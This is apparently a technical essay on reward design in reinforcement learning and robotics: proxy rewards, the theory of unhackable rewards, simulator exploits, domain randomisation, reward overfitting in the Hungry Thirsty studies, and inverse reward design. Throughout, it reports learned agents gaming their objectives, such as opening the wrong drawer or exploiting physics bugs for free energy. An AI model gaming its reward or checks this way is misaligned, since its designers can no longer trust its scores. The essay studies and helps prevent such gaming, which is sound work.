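Greater capability didn't always do harm. One proxy reward in Riverraid encouraged the player to stay alive while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, and the plane earned points for passing checkpoints, so their scores rose too.

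A proxy can correlate with the true reward and still be unsafe to optimise. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation in four tasks, using 30 episodes of each policy they checked. The correlation was negative in only one task, but the true reward also fell in tasks where the correlation was positive. The correlation was usually weaker after training than near the start, so measurements from early policies can overestimate how well the proxy tracks the true reward later on.

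### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what a proxy would need to rule out such failures entirely. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

A proxy reward is unhackable if switching to a policy with a higher proxy score never lowers the true reward. It may still give two policies the same score when one has a higher true reward.

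One example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms. Cleaning each room is worth 1 point, but the designer rewards the robot for only some of them.

| What the robot cleans | True reward | Proxy: attic only | Proxy: attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen, plus the attic half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The attic-only proxy ranks the first policy above the second, but the true reward does the opposite. The two-room proxy ranks them equally. It is unhackable as long as the robot cleans a fixed set of rooms, because the one room it leaves out can never outweigh a room it counts.

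The third row, which is not in the paper, shows what changes when a policy can act at random. The two-room proxy gives that policy 0.5 and the attic-only policy 1, but the true reward gives them 1.5 and 1. The proxy ranks the attic-only policy higher because it counts that policy's extra half room and ignores the whole room that only the random policy cleans.

Skalse and colleagues prove that in finite environments where the designer allows all stochastic policies, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The exception is when the true reward gives every policy the same score.

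The argument is simplest for policies that can choose a plan at random at the start and then stick to it. Suppose the proxy and the true reward agree on the best and worst policies, and let M(p) be the policy that follows the best plan with probability p and the worst otherwise. Another policy might match M(0.5) on the proxy but M(0.7) on the true reward. M(0.6) then beats it on the proxy and loses to it on the true reward, so the pair of rewards is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if every policy matches the same mixture under both rewards, which means that both rank all policies identically.

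The theorem still holds when the search is limited to near-optimal policies or to nearly deterministic ones. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a list always allows a useful unhackable proxy, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. For example, if a list has only two policies and one has a higher true reward, a proxy can only rank them the same way, tie them or reverse them. None of these gives a proxy that is unhackable, useful and different from the true reward.

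The theorem means that a designer can almost never prove a simplified objective safe by this standard, though a particular search may still go well. A proxy counts as hackable even if the only two policies it ranks wrongly differ by a tiny amount, or if no search would reach them. It also counts as hackable if it merely undervalues some excellent but complicated policy, which is a missed opportunity rather than a danger. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict.

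*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition of reward hacking. The designer chooses a base policy, such as typical human driving, on which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy.

By that definition, whether the drawer-opening arm was hacking its reward depends on how bad a mistake is. Suppose opening the middle drawer earns 1 point and a wrong-drawer failure loses c points. Training with Robometer changed the average true reward by 0.102 − 0.109c, so the trained policy is worse than the initial one if c is more than about 0.94. Training therefore helped if opening the wrong drawer is only a nuisance, but it probably did harm if that drawer holds something fragile.

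### Checks on a trained policy

Designers can rarely prove that an objective has no exploits, so they have to look for them. The simplest checks come first, and each later check can catch exploits that the earlier ones miss.

Watching episodes needs no extra programming and would immediately reveal the flipped brick or the dragging torso. If trained policies show a pattern of unwanted behaviour, Knox and colleagues advise checking whether the reward encourages it and, if so, changing the reward so that it doesn't. The designer should watch some of the highest-scoring episodes as well as random ones, and from more than one camera angle, since the gripper's behaviour looked right from only one viewpoint.

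Someone who watches random episodes can easily miss rare behaviour. If an exploit occurs in 1 episode out of 50, they have only a 33 per cent chance of seeing it in 20 episodes, and need to watch about 150 for a 95 per cent chance. People also can't see excessive motor torque or a slightly wrong contact force.

A log of each reward term's total can cover thousands of episodes. For the flipped brick, it would show steady reward from the grasping term and none from stacking, but so would the log for an arm that has learned to lift the brick and not yet to stack it. The designer should therefore also record quantities that earn no reward, such as whether the fingers are touching the brick. The log still won't show outcomes the designer didn't think to measure.

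Plotting the task metric against the training score shows whether the two have diverged. The plot would reveal the arm that never fitted its nut and the car that never joined the highway. The metric must not come from the same judge as the reward, or the judge's mistakes will affect both. The designer should also repeat the plot after enlarging the network or training for longer, because the true reward fell suddenly in Pan and colleagues' experiments.

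A single success rate would still not show how often the arm opens the wrong drawer, so it helps to sort failures by kind and to count side effects even when the task succeeds. Luo and colleagues counted every simulated episode in which the arm opened the wrong drawer, whether or not it also opened the right one. The share of such episodes rose by 15.7 percentage points with Robometer and by 5.0 with the simulator's record.

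A designer who has no task metric to plot can compare policies with a trusted one as a rough substitute. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies by measuring how much their choice of actions differed from that of a policy people had already judged acceptable. Each detector they report did poorly on at least one of five tasks, with less than a 60 per cent chance of giving a bad policy a higher alarm score than a good one. This method may also flag a policy that differs from the trusted one because it is better.

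Testing in unseen environments reveals behaviour that works only under the training conditions. Poor results there don't always mean that the objective is wrong. DeepMind (2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and learned to follow an expert that was doing so. The reward was correct, but the agent would visit the spheres in the wrong order if it followed a guide that did. DeepMind calls this goal misgeneralisation. The designer can tell the two problems apart by computing the training score in the new environment. If wrong behaviour scores high, the objective is at fault, but if it scores low, the objective is penalising the failure correctly and more varied training may be enough to fix it.

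Testing in a few new environments may miss the one that reveals the problem. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues trained an arm to stack a cube of a named colour, with a decoy cube nearby. In one of three arrangements of the objects, training with Robometer raised the share of episodes in which the arm stacked the decoy from 20 to 69 per cent. In the other two, it didn't increase the share. A designer who tested only one arrangement, chosen at random, would have had a two-in-three chance of missing the problem.

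The last check is to search for environments in which the objective function fails. In a simulator, a second search can vary object positions, friction or lighting to find cases where the policy has a high training score but a poor task metric. Assisted Reward Design is one method for finding environments worth showing to the designer. This kind of search takes a lot of computation, and it finds only failures that the task metric measures.

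For learned judges, Luo and colleagues offer a version that needs no training. The designer runs the initial policy, sorts its episodes by outcome, and compares each unwanted outcome's average score with the scores of the episodes it could replace. If the unwanted outcome scores higher, the rule predicts that it will become more common. In the drawer task, opening the wrong drawer could replace any other episode, and most of those scored poorly. In the stacking task, the initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the right cube, and would become more common only where the judge scored it higher. The rule identified the bad arrangement in advance, and its predictions were correct in all nine studies in which Luo and colleagues tried it. It can't be used to predict a trick that the initial policy never performs, such as one the robot discovers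 only after learning to grasp.

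## Keeping the search from exploiting the simulator

The arm that opened the wrong drawer would have done the same in a perfect simulator, because its reward model gave that outcome a high score. A search can also go wrong when the objective function is right, because an error in the simulated physics may let a movement that no real robot could make get the highest score.

Karl Sims ran into both problems when he evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, in work published in 1994. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) recount in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* that he first scored walking by average ground speed over ten seconds, and the search produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over. A real tower would also pick up speed as it fell, so the fault was in the objective, and Sims corrected it by letting each creature settle before he started measuring. When he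 scored jumping, some creatures knocked the corners of two body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code and threw them into the air, so the simulator itself needed fixing. Outtakes in the video that Sims presents in *Evolved Virtual Creatures* show some of the tricks his searches found.

Running the policy on a physical robot helps to distinguish simulator faults from a faulty objective. Behaviour that depends on a simulator fault should fail on the robot, while behaviour caused by a faulty objective can persist. For example, Luo and colleagues' arm opened the wrong drawer about as often on hardware as in simulation.

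### Free energy and other faults

Simple methods of computing motion make a small error in every time step. Sims began with Euler's method, which assumes that velocity and force stay constant during a step. It worked well for ordinary movements, but some swimming creatures twitched small body parts very fast and swam unrealistically fast as a result.

A part that swings like a weight on a spring shows where the energy comes from. Let x be its position, v its velocity, ω its frequency in radians per second and h the time step. Euler's method computes the next position and velocity as

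x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hω²x

The energy per unit of mass is ½(v² + ω²x²). Putting x′ and v′ into this formula gives (1 + h²ω²) times the old energy, although a real spring would add none. With steps of 1 millisecond, a part that swings once a second gains about 4 per cent more energy in one second. A part that swings ten times a second has about 51 times its initial energy after one second.

A quick check is therefore to rerun a finished policy with a shorter time step. Halving the step here cuts the gain from 51 times to about 7 times, whereas the score of a sound gait should hardly change. The check won't reveal a wrong friction value or a motor that is too strong, because those errors are the same at any step length.

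Simulated contact with the ground can also give a robot free energy. Nick Cheney's simulator for soft robots saved computation by using longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. Lehman and colleagues describe how the search shrank the robots to a few cells. The robots' lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the physics engine pushed them out again, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor. A cell falling at 1 metre per second sinks up to 1 millimetre in a 1-millisecond step and up to 1 centimetre in a 10-millisecond step. If the engine pushes back like a spring, the energy it adds grows with the square of the depth, so the longer step can add 100 times as much. Cheney's team increased the damping at the ground, set a larger minimum size and changed how the program chose the time step.

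Robert Feldt ran a search for software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier, using a score that favoured low forces on the aircraft and pilot. Some controllers produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the recorded value rolled over to zero and earned a perfect score. In the video game NERO, players were training simulated robots to walk around walls, but a bug in the game engine let the robots wiggle up the walls instead.

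Repairing a simulator's faults one at a time may not be enough to stop a search from exploiting it. In one story collected by Lehman and colleagues, physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search put all the atoms at a single point. They corrected their model, and the next search found results that broke another physical law. The collection is a "greatest hits" selection of 32 stories from 90 submissions, so it doesn't show how common such faults are.

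### Too little noise and too much

A simulator without bugs still differs from reality. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how the amount of simulated noise affects the reality gap. They measured the sensors and motors of a Khepera robot, built a simulator from the measurements, and evolved neural networks to avoid obstacles or drive to a lamp. For each task they ran five searches with no noise, five with the measured amount and five with twice that. They scored the controllers out of 10 for how well they behaved in simulation and for how closely the physical robot matched that behaviour.

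| Simulated noise | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Twice as measured | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective and each average covers only five controllers, so the smaller differences mean little. The failure of one controller evolved without noise is more informative. In simulation, it always turned through exactly 90 degrees, so it circled the arena indefinitely. The physical robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, so it left this circuit and hit obstacles on the side the controller ignored.

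Another controller, evolved with double noise, relied on that noise to move the robot. When the robot faced the lamp, the light on its two sensors was too weak to drive both wheels forward, but random jumps in the simulated readings regularly drove them. On the physical robot, which had less noise, the controller jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall. Its behavior there scored 2 out of 10 for how well it matched the simulation.

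Noise can also affect the search itself. Anil Seth found that high noise levels led to more complex behaviour in a simulated Khepera that had to find its way home, and that noise could speed up evolution. But faster evolution in simulation doesn't mean the controllers will transfer better.

### Varying the simulator between trials

The double noise was present in every trial, so a controller could depend on it. *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope of Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) therefore recommends randomly changing the simulator's settings between trials and scoring each policy by its average performance over several trials.

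Suppose a sound policy scores 0.7 in every trial, while another scores 1 when the simulator has a certain quirk and 0.1 when it doesn't. If the quirk is always present, the search selects the policy that exploits it. If each trial independently has a 50 per cent chance of having the quirk, that policy's expected score is 0.55, below the sound policy's 0.7. With two trials, it still has a 25 per cent chance of scoring higher, because both may have the quirk. With 20 trials, the chance is about 6 per cent.

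How much to vary a feature depends on whether it represents something real. Jakobi advises varying real features, such as the way the wheels respond to motor commands, by roughly as much as the model might be wrong. Other features exist only because the program needs some value to run. The designer should vary those so widely that a policy does best by ignoring them.

Jakobi tested this on a Khepera that had to drive down a corridor, pass a light on one side, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. The simulator, about 300 lines of code, had no junction. When the robot reached the end of one straight corridor, the program turned it 90 degrees and put it in the middle of another. This left a solid wall behind the robot where a real maze would have an opening, so the program made the sensor readings from that part of the wall high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. The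 corridors were 13 to 23 centimetres wide, the first was 40 to 60 centimetres long, and the robot started up to 22.5 degrees off course.

Jakobi reports that controllers that scored reliably in this crude simulator behaved very robustly on the physical robot. A second experiment, in which a robot had to tell a triangle from a square by sight, gave the same result. The simulator's accuracy evidently mattered less than preventing policies from relying on its inaccurate parts. But two corridors could stand in for a maze because the Khepera's infrared sensors reach only about 8 centimetres. Jakobi also warns that with too much variation, the search may find no reliable controller.

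Researchers in reinforcement learning call this approach domain randomisation. For a legged robot, they might vary the floor's friction, the trunk's mass, the strength of the motors and the delay before a command takes effect. The designer usually chooses the ranges, but a language model can also propose them.

### The cost of evaluation

Testing every combination of s settings for each of p simulator parameters takes s^p trials per policy. Five parameters at four settings each need 4⁵ = 1,024 trials. A search with 100 policies per generation for 300 generations would then run about 30.7 million episodes instead of 30,000. At 16 seconds per episode, that is almost 16 years of simulated time.

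Random sampling takes far fewer episodes. With ten random combinations per policy, the same search runs 300,000 episodes, but a policy that fails in just one of the 1,024 combinations has a 99 per cent chance of never being tested in that one. Pinville, Koos and colleagues note in *How to Promote Generalisation in Evolutionary Robotics* that researchers in the field assess controllers in only one or a few environments, which doesn't guarantee good performance in new ones. One possible remedy is to evolve the environments too, selecting those in which the current policies fail.

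Reinforcement learning can cover more combinations because it usually trains one policy at a time. With 4,096 simulated robots, each of the 1,024 combinations can appear four times in every round. Ten parameters at four settings each have more than a million combinations, which is too many for this system to cover.

### Motions that motors cannot perform

Randomisation doesn't help with a fault present in every version of the simulator. If the simulated motors can always reverse instantly, a policy can rely on that. The designer can put realistic limits on the motors, or add penalties for effort and jerky commands. Sims limited the force at each joint according to the cross-section of the parts it connected. He also discarded creatures whose parts stayed stuck inside each other.

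A limit applies no matter how much reward the robot could gain by exceeding it, but a penalty works only if it outweighs that gain. Suppose a robot has 12 motors and each command changes by 0.2 units at every step. With the squared jerkiness penalty and weight that Chen and colleagues used for their humanoid, the penalty for this vibration is only 0.048 points per step. If the vibration exploits a contact error and adds 0.1 to the speed reward, the total reward still rises. Squaring the changes makes the penalty weakest against small, fast movements, the kind that gave Sims's swimmers free energy.

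Recent work on legged robots suggests that transfer doesn't require a long list of such terms. Seo and colleagues trained humanoids with a short reward, and the resulting policies walked on hardware. Their training also included rough ground and pushes, so the result doesn't show which of these measures made the transfer work. A long list doesn't ensure a gentle gait either, since the 21-term reward in Xing and colleagues' comparison produced hard footfalls.

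### Predicted transfer as an objective

With limits, penalties and randomisation, the designer has to guess where the simulator is wrong. Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, describe a way to use the physical robot to find out, which they call the transferability approach:

1. Evolve policies in simulation and run a few of them on the physical robot.
2. For each one, measure the disparity, meaning the difference between its simulated and physical behaviour.
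3. Use these measurements to build a model that predicts the disparity of untested policies from a short description of each.
4. Search for policies with a high task score and a low predicted disparity, keeping the two as separate objectives.

Only a few policies have to run on hardware, which saves a lot of time. Jakobi notes that Floreano and Mondada's obstacle-avoidance experiment, which tested every controller on the physical Khepera, took 65 hours for 100 generations.

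Suppose a designer describes each gait of a four-legged robot by the share of time all four feet are off the ground. The designer has tested the walk and the run on hardware, and the model estimates the trot's disparity by drawing a straight line between the disparities of those two gaits.

| Gait | Time off the ground | Simulated distance | Physical distance | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 0% | 5 m | 4.8 m | 0.2 m |
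| Trot | 10% | 7 m | not tested | 2.4 m (predicted) |
| Run | 40% | 12 m | 3 m | 9 m |

A search that used only simulated distance would choose the run, which covers the least ground on the physical robot. With both objectives, all three gaits are on the Pareto front. If the designer then tests the trot on the robot and it covers 6.8 metres, its disparity falls to 0.2 metres. The trot now dominates the walk, and the new measurement can be added to the model's training data.

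Running often transfers worse than walking because it depends more on how the robot's mass is distributed. A running robot can't correct its balance by pushing on the ground while all its feet are in the air. If the simulated rotation rate of the trunk is off by 30 degrees a second, a flight of 0.2 seconds adds a 6-degree error before the robot lands. A slow walk keeps some feet on the ground, so the robot can correct the error sooner. The fastest gait in simulation may therefore be a poor choice for hardware, even if nothing in the simulator is badly wrong.

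The task score has to remain an objective because a robot that stands still has almost no disparity. If the designer combined the two objectives in a weighted sum and gave disparity too much weight, standing still would again score best.

Disparity is also only a proxy for failure on hardware. Jakobi counts a controller as having crossed the reality gap if it does its task on the physical robot, even if it moves differently than it did in simulation. A robot that avoids every obstacle by a different route would have a high disparity and still succeed. The model's predictions can also be wrong, especially for a gait unlike any the designer has tested, and the search may favour a policy because of such an error. Testing some of the most unusual policies on hardware helps correct the model.

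Researchers have since applied the idea to harder walking problems. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire* (2013) uses it to find a collection of walking gaits for a physical robot in less time. *Optimization of Humanoid Walking Controller*, by Oliveira, Doncieux and colleagues, applies it to the small humanoid DARwIn-OP, using predicted transfer alongside several other measures of walking computed only in simulation.

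Josh Bongard and colleagues used hardware tests to correct the simulator instead. In separate searches, they evolved simulators that predicted a four-legged robot's behaviour and movements that would reveal the most about the robot. They then evolved controllers in the best simulator, and many of them worked on the robot. When the robot lost a leg, its sensor readings changed, and the simulator search replaced the four-legged simulations with three-legged ones. The team could then evolve a new gait for the damaged robot.

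## Revising the function by trial and error

A designer who finds a fault, whether on hardware or by watching episodes, usually adjusts a weight or a term in the objective function, trains again, watches the new policy, and repeats until the behaviour looks right. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 expert users of reinforcement learning, and 92 per cent had designed their latest reward by trial and error. Eight of the teams behind the driving papers told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had also used trial and error.

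Trial and error catches gross failures. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the published driving rewards, perhaps because the designers had found and removed them during tuning. But a function tuned until one learner behaves well may suit that learner and still specify the task incorrectly.

### Shaping mixed into the task

Knox and colleagues closely examined 10 driving papers, eight of which are among the 13 that clearly used shaping. None of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether shaping could change the best policy. Only two acknowledged using it. One team rewarded its car for staying near the centre of the track and reported that the car missed the best racing line as a result.

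Another reward penalised changing lanes, which usually encourages steady driving but also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Knox and colleagues suggest a way to find such subtle loopholes. The designer takes a trajectory with a fault, changes it as little as possible to remove the fault, and compares the two returns. If the car earns 100 points by passing close to the pedestrian and 98 by moving over and back, the function encourages the fault.

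Only three of the eight papers reported the return of their trained policies. Without it, a reader can't easily tell whether a car crashed because the reward favoured crashing or because the search failed to maximise the reward.

Knox and colleagues object to tuning the task to suit a particular learner, but they accept trial and error in two cases. Designers may tune shaping terms defined separately, since those are part of the solution. They may also correct the true reward after learning something from a trained policy about what they want. For example, someone who watches a robot drag its torso may realise that the torso should stay off the ground.

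### The Hungry Thirsty experiments

Booth and colleagues tested whether a reward that works with one learner also works with another. They used Hungry Thirsty, a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The learner moves, eats or drinks on each of 200 steps. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step and can drink only at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry.

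A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

[hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, neither]

The task metric is therefore [0, 0, 1, 1]. Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1 and removed functions that obviously rewarded staying at the water, which left 5,196 functions. They trained a simple learner, Q-learning, ten times with each function and ranked the functions by the task metric over all of training. Then they changed the discount factor or the learning rate (how far each experience shifts the learner's estimates) and ranked the functions again.

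They also used 107 human-written functions to compare four algorithms: Q-learning, DDQN (a neural-network version of Q-learning), and PPO and A2C, which both adjust a policy directly. The table shows the correlation between the rankings, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

| Settings compared | Functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
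| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| A2C and DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| PPO and DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| DDQN and Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |
| A2C and Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.07 means that two settings rank 53.5 per cent of pairs of functions in the same order, barely more than the 50 per cent expected by chance. Booth and colleagues call this reward overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data too closely.

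Chance probably explains part of the disagreement. If an agent learns almost nothing from many of the 5,196 functions, their ranking depends mostly on luck, even with ten runs each. One function written by a participant, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], averaged 232,055 well-fed steps over training with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, but picking the most extreme case out of many had exaggerated it.

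The best evidence comes from two settings that Booth and colleagues retested 1,000 times. With rewards of [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], the learner was fed for about 47 of the 200 steps in each episode at a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 6 at 0.99.

For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 functions was the plain task metric, so shaping didn't help either of them. For Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99, the best function was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05. Because every episode has the same length, this function ranks policies exactly as the metric does, so any advantage must come from how it affects learning.

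Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair. Suppose a team tunes a reward while its algorithm includes a new component, then removes the component and sees performance fall. Performance may have fallen because the component is useful, or because the reward was tuned to it.

### Thirty people design a reward

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty. All had studied or used reinforcement learning; 17 were PhD students and 7 were advanced undergraduates. The ten whose agents did best would receive a bonus. The participants tried an average of 4.1 different rewards. All but one added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone.

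Booth and colleagues checked the submitted rewards by computing the best policy for each and scoring it by the task metric, so the learning algorithm could not affect the results. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards led to the right behaviour. With food and water in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 16 people (53 per cent) had written a reward that failed to encode the task. The layout changed at random each time a participant trained an agent, so someone who saw only easy layouts would have had no warning that their reward could fail.

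The study's other main figure is that 68 per cent of people overfitted their rewards. This is 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on every reward each person had tried, using standard versions of three algorithms. They counted a person as overfitting if, with any of the three algorithms, a discarded reward beat the submitted one by more than 20,000 well-fed steps.

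That threshold is low. Averaged over 5,000 training episodes, it is four of the 200 steps in each episode. The test also doesn't check whether the submitted reward was better with the person's own algorithm, so some of the 15 may just have chosen badly. Other cases were clear, such as the person who discarded a reward that averaged 138,092 with DDQN and submitted one that averaged 1,031.

### Judging each step when the learner maximises a sum

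Most participants (83 per cent) chose their reward values by asking how good each condition was. One reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, being both was worst, and thirst was worse than hunger, and so chose the reward [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1].

The order seems sensible, but the learner maximises total reward. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the smaller grid. If the learner reaches the food without becoming thirsty, it can eat for about ten steps on average before it has to go back for water.

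| Behaviour | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat until thirsty | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1 | −9 |
| Whole trip | 28 | 0.13 | 3.7 |
| Stay at the water and drink | 28 | 0.3 | 8.4 |

Staying at the water earns more than twice as much as the trip, although the learner never eats. The real gap is larger, because the learner has a 61 per cent chance of becoming thirsty before it reaches the food. Booth and colleagues confirm that the best policy for this reward is to drink indefinitely.

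About 30 per cent of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned against giving a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, because the learner would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. The same person then submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which gives a reward of 0.5 for that state. When the food is three steps away, a successful trip earns about 0.71 per step and drinking earns 0.5, so the learner eats. When the food is nine steps away, a successful trip earns only about 0.5 per step, and because some trips fail, drinking is the better policy.

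This is the same error as rewarding a walking robot so generously for standing still that it has no reason to walk.

### How far a gridworld speaks for robots

Hungry Thirsty is one small task with a known metric, and Booth and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The correlations in particular may not carry over to a legged robot, because its designer usually starts from a reward that others have used and wouldn't consider most of the thousands of arbitrary combinations in the experiment.

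The finding about totals probably carries over to robots, because it concerns how people reason rather than how the grid works. If anything, the arithmetic is harder for a robot, because a humanoid reward may have 20 terms on different scales, whereas Hungry Thirsty has four numbers to set. The driving rewards that scored a crash higher than staying parked suggest that professional researchers make similar mistakes on real projects.

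There is also some evidence in robotics of reward functions being overfitted to an algorithm. Some researchers redesigned legged-robot rewards to suit algorithms that reuse old data, but Sabatini, Li and Hutter got good results by correcting the algorithm alone, so the reward was probably the wrong part to change.

### A more disciplined loop

The following procedure combines advice from Knox et al. and Booth et al. with lessons from what went wrong in the experiments. Neither group tested the whole procedure.

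1. **Fix the task metric before training.** Write down how you will judge the finished robot, and log that measure separately from the reward. Change it only if you learn something new about what you want.
2. **Keep shaping separate.** Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once for the task and once as a setting that helps the algorithm learn. Where possible, use potential-based shaping, which leaves the best policies unchanged.
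3. **Add up a few trajectories by hand.** Include a lazy one, a failed one, and one from the hardest layout.
4. **Change one thing at a time.** The 30 participants could change the reward, algorithm and settings together, which makes it hard to tell which change mattered.
5. **Train with several random seeds.** A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, so different seeds show how much the result depends on luck.
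6. **Retest the best candidates.** Use new seeds, another algorithm, longer training and unfamiliar layouts. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers often train their final policy for longer than any they tested while tuning.

Suppose two rewards are equally good, each producing a working gait in half of its training runs. With one run each, they will appear to differ half the time. With five runs each, one will beat the other by at least two successes about a third of the time. If a designer tries ten such rewards, there is a 27 per cent chance that at least one will succeed in all five runs. The new seeds in the last step guard against choosing a reward that succeeded by chance.

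Testing 20 changes with five seeds each takes 100 training runs. That is about 25 hours at 15 minutes per run, the time Seo and colleagues needed for their humanoids, or about 15 days at three and a half hours per run. Changing one thing at a time can also miss improvements that require two changes together, such as raising both the speed reward and the effort penalty. A designer who suspects this should test the two together, then remove each change in turn to see whether it was needed.

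### Treating the written function as evidence

Even a careful designer tests only some of the situations a robot will meet. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) therefore treats a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, interpreted in the context of the environments the designer had in mind.

Suppose someone writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The test maps contain no lava, so the designer never thinks about it. Any value for lava would have produced the same behavior on those maps, so the written reward says nothing about whether lava is safe. The method expresses this with a formula for how likely a designer is to write reward w̃ if the true reward is w:

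P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is the value, according to w, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in the training environment. β represents how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

The robot also needs a cautious way to use those probabilities. Suppose it loses 1 point per step, the direct route takes 5 steps and crosses one square of lava, and a detour takes 8. If lava might be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, the direct route scores −15, −5 or +5, while the detour always scores −8. The direct route is better on average, but the method compares the worst cases, so the robot takes the detour.

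Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps that were 5 per cent lava. Robots that used the method entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when the designer had provided no way to recognise lava. The advantage was smaller when a classifier first sorted each square into one of the known terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

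This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that would help it, such as a shortcut or, in the paper's example, a giant pot of gold. The method also assumes that the designer's errors are random and that the written reward works reasonably well in the training environment. It would therefore misinterpret rewards like those in Booth and colleagues' study, where participants often made the same systematic error and five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easy layout.

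In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan use the same idea to make reward functions easier to write. Normally, a designer adjusts one function until it works in every test environment, and fixing the robot's behavior in one environment often breaks it in another. In their method, the designer writes a separate function for each environment, and the program looks for a common reward that would explain them all. The function for one room might set how far a robot arm should stay from a person's head, and the function for another how far it should stay from a vase.

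Ratner and colleagues tested this with 30 people on a grid and 60 people setting four weights for a simulated seven-joint arm. Writing a separate function for each environment took 51.4 per cent less time on average than writing one function for all of them. It also lowered regret, the true reward lost by not following the best trajectory, by 69.8 per cent in new environments. Applying the same inference to the single function improved its results on the grid, but the separate functions still did better.

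The participants were online workers who saw the desired trajectory and only had to reproduce it, whereas a real designer often has to work out what the robot should do. In follow-up studies, the benefit largely disappeared when each environment contained all five relevant features or only two of them. The time saving was significant with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine.

Someone still has to choose the environments. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, let a program propose them:

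1. The designer writes a reward that works in the current environments.
2. The program estimates which true rewards could explain it.
3. It searches for a new environment in which the designer's answer would rule out as many of those rewards as possible.
4. The designer checks the robot's behaviour there and revises the reward.

He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. With simulated designers, it reduced regret faster than choosing random environments or the most crowded ones. Some of the useful environments looked easy, including one where the car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles.

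The researchers also had 14 robotics experts from their own institution design rewards over four rounds. The proposed environments led to the fewest violations, such as collisions, leaving the road or stopping. These environments also revealed faults that were not counted as violations, including near-collisions.

All three methods are hard to apply to a walking robot because they require computing the behavior each candidate reward would produce. The experiments used planners that could do this quickly. With 500 candidate rewards and 100 possible environments, He and Dragan's method would need 50,000 plans per round. If each plan were instead a 15-minute training run, one round would take more than a year on a single machine. He and Dragan leave combining their method with reinforcement learning as an open problem.

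### Measuring agreement before training

A designer can avoid much of this training by first checking whether the reward ranks trajectories as a person would. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures this agreement. Muslimani and colleagues tested it on Hungry Thirsty with rewards from Booth and colleagues' study. When practitioners saw two reward functions and nothing else, 55 per cent of them did no better than chance at choosing the one that trained better policies, which suggests that reading a formula is a poor check.

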